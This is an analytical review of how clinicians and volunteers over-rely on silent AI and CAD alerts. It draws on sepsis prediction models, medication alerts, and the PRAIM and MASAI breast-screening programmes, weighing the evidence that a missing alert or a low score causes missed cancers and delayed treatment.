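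Lyell and colleagues expected students to rely on the software more when tasks were harder, but found no such effect. When the software failed to warn them, students missed 79% of errors on lists of three drugs and 75% on lists of eight. Interrupting them with a dose calculation made no difference either. This was a weak test because the longer lists were barely harder. Without the software, students missed 48% of errors on the longer lists and 46% on the shorter ones. The students also had no time limit and no other patients to look after.

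### How much the students checked

The system logged which pages of the drug reference each student opened. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used these logs to find that students checked less when they had the software. Significantly fewer opened the page on the unsafe drug when the software failed to warn them than when they had no software.

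Among students who opened the page, 35% still missed the error without software and 46% missed it when the software gave no warning. That 11-point rise is much smaller than the 30-point rise among all students in these scenarios, so most of the extra misses probably came from students who never opened the page. This is better evidence of a shortened search than the small change in gaze in the Nottingham study.

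When students used the reference, they spent 34% of their time on it without software, 27% when the software was wrong and 18% when it was right. They may have read it more when the software was wrong than when it was right because false alerts gave them something to look up.

Students also spent a smaller share of their time on the reference when the list was longer (20%, compared with 34% for the shorter list). By a rough calculation, they read for about a minute with either list, which is 8 seconds per drug on the longer list and 18 on the shorter one. Yet they missed no more errors with the longer list, which puzzled the researchers. Students opened the page on the unsafe drug about as often with either list, so they may have been skipping the drugs they thought were safe.

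An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that students who missed the unsafe drug had a lower mental workload than those who caught it. This makes overload an unlikely explanation for the misses, but it doesn't prove that low effort caused them, because finding an error and working out what to do about it also takes effort.

### A negative sepsis screen

*Failed Interpretation of Screening Tool* (Cable, Murphy and Martin, 2017) discusses an 88-year-old man who came to an emergency department with back pain and low oxygen. His chest X-ray suggested heart failure or early pneumonia. The emergency physician considered antibiotics but held off because the patient looked well and had not screened positive for sepsis. The admitting doctor also held off, partly because of the screen. The next morning the man's condition suddenly worsened, and he died of a bacterial infection within days.

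The doctors treated a negative sepsis screen as though it ruled out infection. But a sepsis screen checks for the organ damage that an infection can cause, so a patient can pass it and still need antibiotics for pneumonia. Since the man looked well, his doctors might have waited even without the screen. A second doctor did not correct the first one's decision, but both had seen the same negative result, so their judgements were not independent.

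### What the absence of a sepsis alert is worth

The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use, calculates a risk score from a patient's health record every 15 minutes and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which made the model's weaknesses widely known, covered 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18% of them but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. About 1 in 15 patients had sepsis overall, compared with 1 in 18 of those without an alert, so the absence of an alert was almost no evidence that a patient didn't have sepsis.

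The model may also have depended on what clinicians already suspected. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested sepsis predictions made before clinicians had acted. The Epic model's accuracy was 62% before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. If the score rises mainly after clinicians order tests, a low score may only mean that nobody has suspected sepsis yet. It would then not give a doctor an independent second opinion.

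Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, and the new version performed better than the original in all four. It did nearly as well when they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But in August 2025 more than 100 organizations were still using the original.

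To compare the four systems, Wong and colleagues set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the same version at three Boston-area hospitals, using a threshold that Epic had recommended for initial testing. The risks below follow from the published figures.

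| Hospitals | Version | Sepsis cases missed | Risk of sepsis, all patients | Risk of sepsis, no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 67% | 1 in 15 | 1 in 18 |
| Michigan, 2024–25 | 2 | 40% | 1 in 24 | 1 in 50 |
| Oregon | 2 | 40% | 1 in 16 | 1 in 33 |
| Emory, Georgia | 2 | 40% | 1 in 29 | 1 in 67 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 2 | 40% | 1 in 56 | 1 in 130 |
| Tufts, Boston area | 2 | 38% | 1 in 30 | 1 in 69 |

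The two Michigan studies defined sepsis differently, so their figures are not strictly comparable. With the newer version, the absence of an alert lowers a patient's estimated risk by roughly half, whereas in the screening example at the start it lowered a woman's estimated risk to a ninth. The negative predictive values of 97% to 99% mostly reflect how few patients develop sepsis.

The absence of an alert is also weaker evidence against sepsis in older patients. At Tufts, about 1 in 29 patients over 69 with no alert had sepsis, compared with 1 in 200 of those under 34. Older patients with infections often have no fever and few clear symptoms, as in the case Cable and colleagues describe, so clinicians are more likely to be unsure about them.

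Sometimes there is no alert because the model has not assessed the patient. On Epic's advice, hospitals ignore second-version scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. Between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases in the four systems met the criteria during that hour, before the model had produced a usable score, and Wong and colleagues left them out. Counting them as misses would lower the model's sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. The missing scores may do little harm, because the criteria include a culture and antibiotics, and clinicians had therefore probably recognized most of these cases already. But a clinician who sees no alert may not know whether the score is low or missing.

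### Why a ward differs from a reading room

A radiologist opens every mammogram and records a decision, and a prescriber has to enter every order. A ward monitor, however, can go for days without an alert, and the absence of an alert doesn't prompt anyone to examine the patient. Clinicians who rely on the monitor may visit less often, take fewer measurements or order fewer blood tests, and these changes are harder to detect than a wrong decision about a mammogram.

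If staff take fewer measurements because there has been no alert, the model could also become less likely to raise one later when the patient is getting worse, because it can only use the measurements in the patient's record. This risk is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

Sepsis alerts also compete with many other alarms, and most are false. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed the model's predictions hour by hour, they found 24 false alerts for every true one. That many false alarms might make clinicians distrust the monitor even when it is silent, just as participants distrusted the green cues in the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues.

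Hospitals often mute alerts for some hours after one goes off, to reduce the total number. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, and the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think this is because patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early alert, and the mute then blocks further alerts as sepsis approaches. A clinician who dismisses the first alert and gets no more could think the danger has passed, when the hospital's settings are blocking new alerts.

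A ward also has no equivalent of double reading for patients with no alert, though nurses and doctors on later shifts may notice a problem. Patients with sepsis usually get visibly worse within hours or days, so clinicians are likely to discover a missed case much sooner than a missed cancer, but possibly too late to save the patient.

### Do patients without an alert wait longer for treatment?

Karraz and Shahin use sepsis as an example of misplaced trust in a missing alert, but there seems to be no direct evidence that this trust delays treatment. The closest comparison comes from a study of 178 admissions for severe sepsis at a Spanish hospital (Martin-Rico, Valdivia-Perez and colleagues, 2014, *Assessing the value of a real-time electronic screening algorithm for early detection*). The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 259 minutes when the alert went off and 417 minutes when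 it didn't.

Martin-Rico and colleagues concluded that the alert had sped up treatment. Clinicians might also have waited longer because there was no alert. Or the roughly 35 patients without an alert may have had less obvious symptoms, which would have delayed both the alert and the diagnosis. The comparison is unadjusted, so it can't separate these explanations.

Burgin and colleagues reviewed 226 patients at one American emergency department in 2019, according to MDedge. Patients whose Epic scores reached the alert threshold got antibiotic orders sooner than those whose scores did not. But Burgin told Healio, in *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022), that many of the alerts came well after the antibiotic orders, so those alerts cannot have sped them up. Sicker patients probably got both faster treatment and higher scores.

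Clinicians treat some patients before any alert. About three quarters of the patients who received antibiotics in Burgin's study had scores below the threshold. *Do Customized Electronic Health Records Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians*, by Shimabukuro, Kangelaris and colleagues, describes a larger group in which 1,597 of 7,084 patients got antibiotics before their alert went off. Neither figure shows how many more patients clinicians would have treated early without the software.

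Evidence that alerts help overall doesn't settle the question either, because faster treatment of patients with alerts could outweigh delays for those without. A review of 22 studies linked sepsis alerts in emergency departments to 19% fewer deaths, according to AONL's *Sepsis alert systems in EDs tied to improved outcomes, study finds*. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found that a program for spotting patients who were getting worse was associated with 16% lower mortality in the 30 days after an alert. That comparison didn't cover patients who got worse without an alert.

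A hospital could test whether clinicians rely on the software to catch sepsis by running it for several months with the alerts hidden from staff, then switching them on. Researchers would compare patients from both periods who had sepsis but whose scores never reached the alert threshold. If these patients waited longer for antibiotics or had fewer blood tests after staff could see the alerts, clinicians were probably relying on the software. Switching the alerts on in different wards at randomly chosen times would help rule out other changes in care as the cause. *Effect of a Sepsis Screening Algorithm on Care of Children* (2021) already compares periods with hidden and visible alerts, but only for children with false alerts.

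Reviewers would also need to identify sepsis from the patients' full records. The definition that Wong and colleagues used counts only patients who had cultures and antibiotics. If the lack of an alert reassured clinicians into ordering neither, a patient with sepsis would be counted as not having it, and the study would miss the worst harm it was meant to detect.

Finding enough patients should not be difficult. In the Tufts study, where alerts were hidden, the model missed 399 cases of sepsis in 11 weeks, more than ten times as many as in the Spanish comparison.

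## Screening programmes that act on a "normal" result: Germany and Sweden

Breast screening programmes can measure the harm from false reassurance better than hospital wards can, because they record every reading and can later check cancer registries to see which women they missed. Two large studies cover programmes in which a low AI score changed how radiologists worked. In Germany, the software tagged more than half of all examinations "normal" before anyone read them. In Sweden, a low score meant that one radiologist read the mammogram instead of two.

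### The German tag and safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman. The software came from Vara, and some of PRAIM's authors worked for the company. Hovda and colleagues tested Vara's program on Norwegian mammograms.

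Vara's program scores each examination before a radiologist opens it. It tags the least suspicious examinations, about 57%, as "normal" in the list of cases waiting to be read. The most suspicious 1.5% get no label at first, but if a radiologist judges one of them unsuspicious, the program shows an alert and marks the suspicious area, and she has to confirm or change her decision. Vara calls this the safety net. The program shows neither a tag nor an alert on the remaining 40% or so.

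So the radiologist sees the normal tag before she decides and the alert only afterwards. Eisemann and colleagues argue that this approach limits automation bias, which is plausible for the alert. They also write that the normal tag "may exploit automation bias", because a radiologist who sees it may be less likely to recall a healthy woman. But she would then also be less likely to recall a woman with cancer whose examination was tagged normal.

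In the AI group, the safety net appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their decision in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one cancer for every 11 alerts. The other radiologist might have flagged some of these cancers independently, so Eisemann and colleagues probably go too far in saying that the programme would otherwise have missed all 204. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were present in the 1,156 cases where radiologists rejected the alert.

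The safety net catches cancers that a radiologist has passed and the AI has scored as highly suspicious. If the AI gives a cancer a low score, no alert appears and the radiologist sees a normal tag. The safety net therefore does not protect the women most exposed to false reassurance. It might even add to false reassurance in the untagged middle group, where a radiologist unsure about a spot could pass it, see no alert, and take that as agreement.

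### Radiologists who chose their viewer

PRAIM was not randomized; for each examination, a radiologist could use either Vara's viewer or the usual software. Eisemann and colleagues counted a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two readers submitted the report in Vara's viewer. This put 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group. For 152,970 women in the AI group, only one reader had used the viewer.

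Radiologists could see the tag before they chose a viewer, and it influenced their choice. Some read all the examinations tagged normal in Vara's viewer, which could present them one after another for quick reading, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer at first couldn't zoom in on all four images at once, a feature that helps with difficult cases, and because the consensus conference ran more smoothly if everyone had marked the images in the same program. Because of these choices, 59% of examinations in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53% in the control group.

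Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, given who read them and whether the AI had tagged them. After the correction, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which in some women would never have become dangerous.

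Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those without a tag or a safety-net alert. The means were 39 seconds for tagged examinations and 67 seconds for all the others. PRAIM could measure time only in Vara's viewer, so it can't show how long radiologists would have spent on the same examinations without the tag. Mammograms that the AI scores low may be quicker to read anyway, because they probably have less to look at. In the Dutch eye-tracking experiment, where the same people read the same mammograms with and without AI support, reading time for low-risk examinations fell by only about a fifth with the support.

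Cancer is also very rare in tagged examinations. With the tag available, the programme found one cancer in about 7,700 of them, a number that would take one radiologist 84 hours to read at the mean reading time. When radiologists read these examinations one after another, the rarity of cancer could itself make them miss more cancers, even if they ignore the tag.

### Cancers found despite the tag

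The AI also scored the control group's examinations, though the radiologists who reported them didn't use Vara's viewer. This allows a comparison that Eisemann and colleagues do not make. The counts below are theirs, and the rates are calculated from those counts.

| Examinations that the AI classed as normal | At least one reader used Vara's viewer | Neither reader used it |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 154,891 | 107,164 |
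| Sent to a consensus conference | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Biopsied | 82 (1 in 1,900) | 86 (1 in 1,200) |
| Cancer found | 20 (1 in 7,700) | 25 (1 in 4,300) |

Radiologists using Vara's viewer found 20 cancers, but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. The shortfall of about 16 is consistent with the tag leading radiologists to pass cancers they would otherwise have recalled.

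However, the numbers are small. If the tag had no effect and the two groups were otherwise alike, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The data are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of about two thirds of the cancers.

The way radiologists chose their viewer could also have produced the gap. Suppose a radiologist opened a tagged examination in Vara's viewer, noticed something worrying, and switched to the usual software to zoom in and submit the report. Unless the other reader used Vara's viewer, the patient would count in the control group, and her cancer would look like one found without the tag. Eisemann and colleagues describe radiologists switching for untagged examinations, not for suspicious tagged ones, but the same practical reasons would apply. If just five of the control group's 25 cancers had ended up there this way, the true counts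 would be 25 and 20, and the gap would nearly vanish.

The two groups also had a different mix of radiologists, and a larger share of women in the AI group had dense breasts (36% against 31%). The comparison above does not adjust for any of these differences.

Other features of the study would instead hide a real effect. Radiologists in the control group may have seen the tag in the worklist before opening their usual software. Most women in the AI group also had one reader who did not use Vara's viewer and could still catch cancers the other reader missed. But the presence of that reader also makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to false reassurance. To produce a gap that large, radiologists who saw the tag would have had to overlook roughly 60% or more of the cancers they would otherwise have found, assuming tagged examinations had the same mix of one and two AI users as the AI group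 overall. That is a larger share than in any of the mammography or X-ray experiments, so chance or selection probably accounts for at least part of the gap.

The nearly equal referral rates, 5.2% and 5.1%, show that radiologists did not automatically pass the tagged examinations, but not that they stayed just as careful. Only 20 of the 8,032 women referred in the AI group turned out to have cancer, so the rate mostly reflects how radiologists treated harmless findings. Referring another 16 women would have raised it by only 0.01 percentage points. The recall rate was slightly higher with the tag, which does not support the idea that the tag prevents unnecessary recalls.

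The groups differ more at the next step, biopsy. At the control group's rate, doctors would have taken about 124 biopsies from the tagged women in the AI group, but they took 82. These women may have had fewer abnormalities worth a biopsy, or the tag may also have reassured the doctors who examined them after recall, if those doctors knew about it. Experiments on false reassurance usually stop at the decision to recall, so they would miss such an effect.

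Even if the tag accounted for all 16 missing cancers, that would be one lost cancer per 9,700 tagged women, against 204 diagnoses after safety-net alerts. By the break-even formula, the programme's gains would still have clearly exceeded its losses. Even if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the AI group would have lost only the 20 cancers found there. But a single detection rate for the programme does not show any losses among women whose cancers the AI did not flag.

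PRAIM also counts only cancers found at screening, and the German programme misses some. Lehnen and colleagues cite detection rates of 70% to 72% for 2011 to 2016, despite double reading. A cancer that a radiologist missed because of the tag would appear later, as an interval cancer or at the next screening. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years.

That follow-up may not answer the question either. In Norway, women in the lowest-scoring 50% to 70% of examinations had about 0.7 to 0.9 interval cancers per 1,000. At that rate, between 105 and 140 of the tagged women in the AI group would have interval cancers whatever the radiologists did, and an extra 16 would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. A review of the earlier mammograms could narrow the count to cancers that were already visible on them.

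### One reader instead of two in Sweden

The Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), did not let radiologists choose their cases. A computer randomly assigned 105,934 women in and around Malmö to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms they would read.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used Transpara, the program in the Dutch eye-tracking study, to score each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists saw the score in the worklist and again on the screen as they read. If the score was 8 or more, they could also display marks on suspicious spots after a first look without them. About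 three quarters of examinations scored 1 to 7. If one of these contained a cancer, the only radiologist reading it saw a low score and no marks.

The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists, "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected that a radiologist who knew cancer was unlikely would recall fewer healthy women, and that one who knew it was likely would miss fewer cancers. This approach is nearly the opposite of the old CAD instructions to disregard a missing mark, and more realistic. But a radiologist who becomes less willing to recall women with low scores will sometimes fail to recall one who has cancer, so the design risks some false reassurance to achieve these gains.

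Lång and colleagues reported on the first 80,000 women, mainly to check that the procedure was safe. They would have considered stopping the trial if the detection rate in the AI group had fallen to three cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group. They also divided the AI group's results by score in a post hoc analysis.

| AI score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
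|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 to 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Radiologists still recalled 440 women with scores of 1 to 9, 114 of them because they had reported a symptom such as a lump. An AI that sees only the images can't take symptoms into account. If a programme keeps a person involved in low-scoring cases, that person can still use this information, regardless of how carefully they search the mammogram.

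*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported results for all the women. Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers among 53,043 women, compared with 262 among 52,872 without it, a 29% increase in the detection rate. They also did 44% fewer readings (61,248 compared with 109,692). The share of healthy women recalled hardly differed, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without.

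Because the false-positive rate was unchanged in the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues had argued that the scores and marks did not seem to cause harmful automation bias. But a steady rate is evidence against only one kind of bias, in which radiologists recall healthy women because the AI has marked something. False reassurance would leave the rate the same or lower it, so to detect it the researchers had to wait for missed cancers to appear.

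### Interval cancers as a test

MASAI's main outcome, interval cancers, is more relevant here than its detection rate, because interval cancers should rise if low scores often led radiologists to miss visible cancers. The researchers decided in advance to call AI-supported screening no worse than double reading if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening met the target, though the reduction could easily be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 with AI and 93 without. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than 2 cm (38 against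 48).

This is good evidence that AI-supported screening did not cause a large overall increase in missed cancers, even though most mammograms had only one reader. It rules out the worst possibilities, such as radiologists missing so many visible cancers in low-scoring women that the losses outweighed the gains among high-scoring women. The overall result matters most to patients and health services choosing between the two procedures.

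It is much weaker evidence that false reassurance did not occur. At the rate in the first 80,000 women, radiologists in the whole trial would have found about eight cancers among examinations scoring 1 to 7. If low scores had made them miss half of the cancers they could have found there, about the same share as in the 2004 British study, they would have missed another eight. Even if all eight became interval cancers within two years, they would account for only eight of the 82. The confidence interval runs from about 60 to 110 interval cancers in the AI group, so the trial could not have detected an effect of that size.

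In earlier reviews that Lång and colleagues cite, 20% to 30% of interval cancers were highly suspicious at screening. At that rate, only about 16 to 25 of the 82 interval cancers would have been highly suspicious, and the AI may have given some of those a score of 10. A radiologist may also wrongly pass a slow-growing cancer that causes no symptoms for years, and it will count as a miss only if the next screening finds it.

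The AI's scores for interval cancers give some idea of where misses occur. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested Transpara on Norwegian mammograms. The version used in MASAI gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. In MASAI, the other 55% of interval cancers would have had one reader and a reassuring or middling score. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers and 44.5% of interval cancers. The upgrade therefore halves the share of screen-detected cancers that score below 10, and so the number that a reassured radiologist could miss, but it does little to flag the cancers that radiologists already miss.

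A high score doesn't mean the AI pointed to the cancer, either. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, the AI marked the right place in 16 of 46 interval cancers and the wrong place in 11. To test for false reassurance with interval cancers, reviewers would have to separate those that the AI marked correctly and a radiologist dismissed from those that were visible but unmarked, because only the unmarked ones could result from trusting the absence of a mark.

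### What the average can hide

MASAI's overall sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, but this doesn't show that radiologists using AI read low-scoring mammograms as well as they would have without it. The AI group had 420 cancers, 338 found at screening and 82 interval cancers. The control group had 355, with 262 found at screening and 93 interval cancers. Because the trial was randomized, both groups probably started with similar numbers of cancers, so about 65 in the control group were neither found at screening nor diagnosed within two years. Some will be found at later screenings, and some might never have caused harm. Most of the difference in sensitivity comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening in the AI group, and a gain that large could easily offset eight or ten more missed cancers among the low-scoring mammograms.

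Hernström and colleagues report that radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI than without it (31 versus 40), although they found 35% more of the other invasive cancers. If lobular cancers had also risen by 35%, the AI group would have had about 54. Lobular cancer tends to spread in thin lines of cells without forming a clear lump, so it can look subtle on a mammogram, and it is more likely than average to become an interval cancer.

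Low scores could have reassured radiologists about these cancers, or a second reader might have caught some of them. But the fall from 40 to 31 could easily be due to chance, and lobular cancer stands out partly because the researchers looked at many subtypes. Hernström and colleagues also note that an earlier study, on a test set with extra cancers, did not find that lobular cancers get lower AI scores. A Spanish study of AI-supported double reading also found relatively fewer lobular cancers, but its numbers were small too. Comparing the types of interval cancer in each group would help, because if radiologists passed more lobular cancers when using AI, these should be over-represented among the AI group's interval cancers.

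Radiologists' behaviour may also change over time. Detection was 20% higher in the AI group than in the control group in the first report, and 29% higher in the second. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have come to trust the AI more as they learned the results of their recalls. That feedback covers only the women they recalled, so trust in low scores may grow mostly because nothing seems to go wrong. Lång and colleagues warned that good results could lead to over-reliance on AI.

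The trial gives some reason to think that these radiologists kept their own judgement when the AI raised an alarm. They were instructed to recall every woman in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of them. It is not known whether they were as independent about low scores. They were also an experienced group. Fourteen of the 16 had read screening mammograms for more than five years, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. In *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026), Amy Patel of the University of Kansas asked how less experienced readers would do, and Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh noted that the trial covered only one round of screening.

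The MASAI team is now working on a more direct test, which trial leader Kristina Lång described to Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* (the headline is wrong, since interval cancers did not increase). The team is running the same AI on the control group's mammograms to compare how radiologists did on low-scoring examinations with and without the score in view. It is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible at the time. Because the trial was randomized, the comparison will avoid the selection bias that makes the German figures hard to interpret.

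The comparison will still be small. The AI group had only about eight cancers in examinations scoring 1 to 7, so even a loss of half might not be statistically significant. Including scores of 8 and 9 would bring the total to about 48, enough to detect a loss of around a third, but those examinations came with marks, so the AI was not silent on them.

The low-scoring women in the AI group also had one reader while those in the control group had two, so a difference in detection could come from losing the second reader rather than from the score. The researchers could avoid this by comparing the AI group with only the first reader's decisions in the control group. In Malmö the second reader sees the first reader's assessment, but the first reads without such help. The first reader knows that a colleague will check her work, which could make her less careful, or quicker to pass a doubtful case,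 but her decisions are still the closest thing in the trial to how a single radiologist would read these mammograms without knowing the score. Many Swedish regions have already started to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University, and a region that no longer reads low-scoring mammograms without the AI will have no such comparison of its own.

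## Laboratory tests of warnings and delayed display

A screening programme can usually try only one way of showing AI results at a time, and may wait years to learn how many cancers its radiologists missed. Psychologists can compare several displays in weeks if they use volunteers instead of radiologists and plant the cancers themselves. They have used such experiments to test whether warning people about the software, or making them answer before they see its marks, reduces over-reliance.

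### Why laboratories use volunteers

Cancers that the detector leaves unmarked are so rare that a realistic experiment needs a very large number of mammograms. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) had each of 24 volunteers read 5,000 mammograms to include just 20 unmarked cancers. A radiologist spending 30 seconds on each mammogram would need about 42 hours to read 5,000.

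The Warwick researchers copied images of cancers from some mammograms and pasted them onto healthy ones, so they knew where every cancer was. Patterson and Kunar (2024) argue in *The message matters* that such experiments can rule out poor displays before anyone pays for a clinical trial.

But the task was very unlike radiology. The volunteers learned to recognise the cancers in a short practice session, and typically answered in one or two seconds. They had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and their mistakes could not harm a patient. In one condition of a later Warwick experiment, one volunteer gave more than 80% of answers in under a fifth of a second, too fast to have looked at the films.

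The researchers also placed each cancer where it would be clear to anyone who looked straight at it, but real cancers are often unclear. In the Dutch eye-tracking study, radiologists had spent more than a second looking at or near most of the cancers they missed. The volunteer experiments are therefore better evidence about people who stop searching too soon than about people who find a doubtful spot and dismiss it.

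### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Kunar and colleagues ran two pairs of experiments. In one pair, every cancer looked the same, and in the other, volunteers searched for four different cancers and four benign masses. Each pair compared people who were given CAD with a separate group who never had it. In the results below, 2% of films showed cancer.

| | Missed, one known cancer | Missed, four different cancers |
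|---|---|---|
| Never had CAD | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| CAD marked the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| CAD marked only the wrong place | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| CAD placed no mark | 25.8% | 16.3% |

When there was only one kind of cancer to find, volunteers using CAD missed two and a half times as many of the unmarked cancers as volunteers who never had it. The software correctly marked 60% of the cancers, but the extra misses among the rest outweighed the gains. Overall, volunteers missed about 11.5% of cancers with CAD and 10.2% without it.

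Part of the loss may be due to rarer cancers and boredom rather than trust in the software. Only 1 in 188 unmarked films showed cancer, compared with 1 in 50 films in the experiment without CAD, and people miss more targets when targets are rarer. The volunteers with CAD also read five times as many films at this low rate of cancer, so they may have been more bored.

The effect did not recur with four different cancers. Volunteers with CAD missed slightly fewer of the cancers it left unmarked than the group without CAD did, and they missed half as many cancers overall. They also called about 36% of healthy films suspicious, compared with 13% in the other group. Some of the unmarked cancers they caught may have been lucky guesses, because they had to say only whether a film showed a mass, not where it was. After a rough correction for guessing, they missed about 24% of the unmarked cancers,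 compared with 23% without CAD, so there is still no sign that CAD made volunteers worse at finding them.

Kunar and colleagues conclude that people missed more cancers when CAD failed to mark them than when they worked without CAD. When few films had cancer, this was true in only one of their two comparisons. When half the films had a mass, the gap appeared with four different cancers, with miss rates of 13.5% when CAD left the cancer unmarked and 8.5% without CAD. A missing mark can make people miss cancers they would otherwise find, but it doesn't always do so, even in the same laboratory with very similar films.

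### Warning people about the marks

Kunar's laboratory later tested whether a warning would help, in three experiments with 40 volunteers each. In each experiment, half the volunteers read a message in favour of CAD's marks and half read one against them. The mild warning said that CAD was likely to make people miss a cancer if they used it incorrectly. The strong warning said that the marks were often wrong and told people to ignore them.

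| Warning | Films with a target | Misses, mark in the wrong place | Misses, no mark | False alarms, healthy film with a mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50% | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Strong | 50% | Fewer | No significant difference | Fewer |
| Strong | 10% | No significant difference | No significant difference | Fewer |

The strong warning reduced misses in only one case, when the mark was in the wrong place and half the films had cancer. Even that result is weak (p = 0.04, with 20 people in each group). Every group received a message, so the difference could also have arisen because praise for the marks made the other volunteers miss more cancers.

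None of the warnings made a significant difference when there was no mark. The experiments were small enough to miss a modest benefit, but there is little reason to expect one, because a person told to ignore the marks has nothing to ignore on an unmarked film. In Meyer's terms, the warning addressed compliance rather than reliance, which is the problem in silent cases. The strong warning also didn't make people search for longer. When half the films showed cancer, people given that warning took 1.6 seconds on average, compared with 1.7 seconds for those told to use the marks.

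A hospital could hardly give the strong warning, because software that everyone ignores is not worth buying. Telling clinicians to stay alert because the AI can make mistakes is much closer to the mild warning. The Australian medical students in the prescribing experiment had a more practical instruction, to check the drug reference every time, but they still missed most of the errors that the software did not flag.

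A warning specifically about unmarked films might work better. It could state, for example, that the software leaves one cancer in ten unmarked, and include images of some of those cancers. The Warwick warnings didn't include this kind of information, so their failure on unmarked films doesn't prove that this one would fail too. But radiologists would have to keep acting on it through thousands of healthy films, with almost no feedback showing why it mattered.

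### A blank screen or "Cancer Absent"

The wording on the screen may matter more than a warning given beforehand. Patterson and Kunar replaced the marks with a written message beside the mammogram. In two experiments, the message appeared only when the software flagged possible cancer. In the other two, every film had a message, which read "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" when the software flagged nothing. Each experiment had between 36 and 39 volunteers, who each read 300 films, 30 of them with cancer.

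Volunteers missed more cancers in the experiments where every film had a message, and the gap between flagged and unflagged cancers was also wider. These results imply that volunteers missed more of the unflagged cancers when the screen showed a message that cancer was absent or unlikely than when it showed no message.

This is more direct evidence than the comparison between Bernstein's "Normal" labels and the missing marks in other studies, because here the films were the same. It is still not conclusive, because Patterson and Kunar report no separate test for the unflagged cancers, and each volunteer saw only ten of them. In one experiment, people also missed more of the cancers labelled "Cancer Likely" than of those with no message, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain. Even so, a company would need a good reason to print "Cancer Absent" on the screen, since leaving it blank takes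 no extra work.

### Answering before the marks appear

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar varied when the computer's marks appeared. Twenty volunteers each read 1,000 mammograms with the marks visible from the start. In another session, they judged each of 1,000 mammograms without marks, then saw the same film with any marks and judged it again. One film in ten showed cancer.

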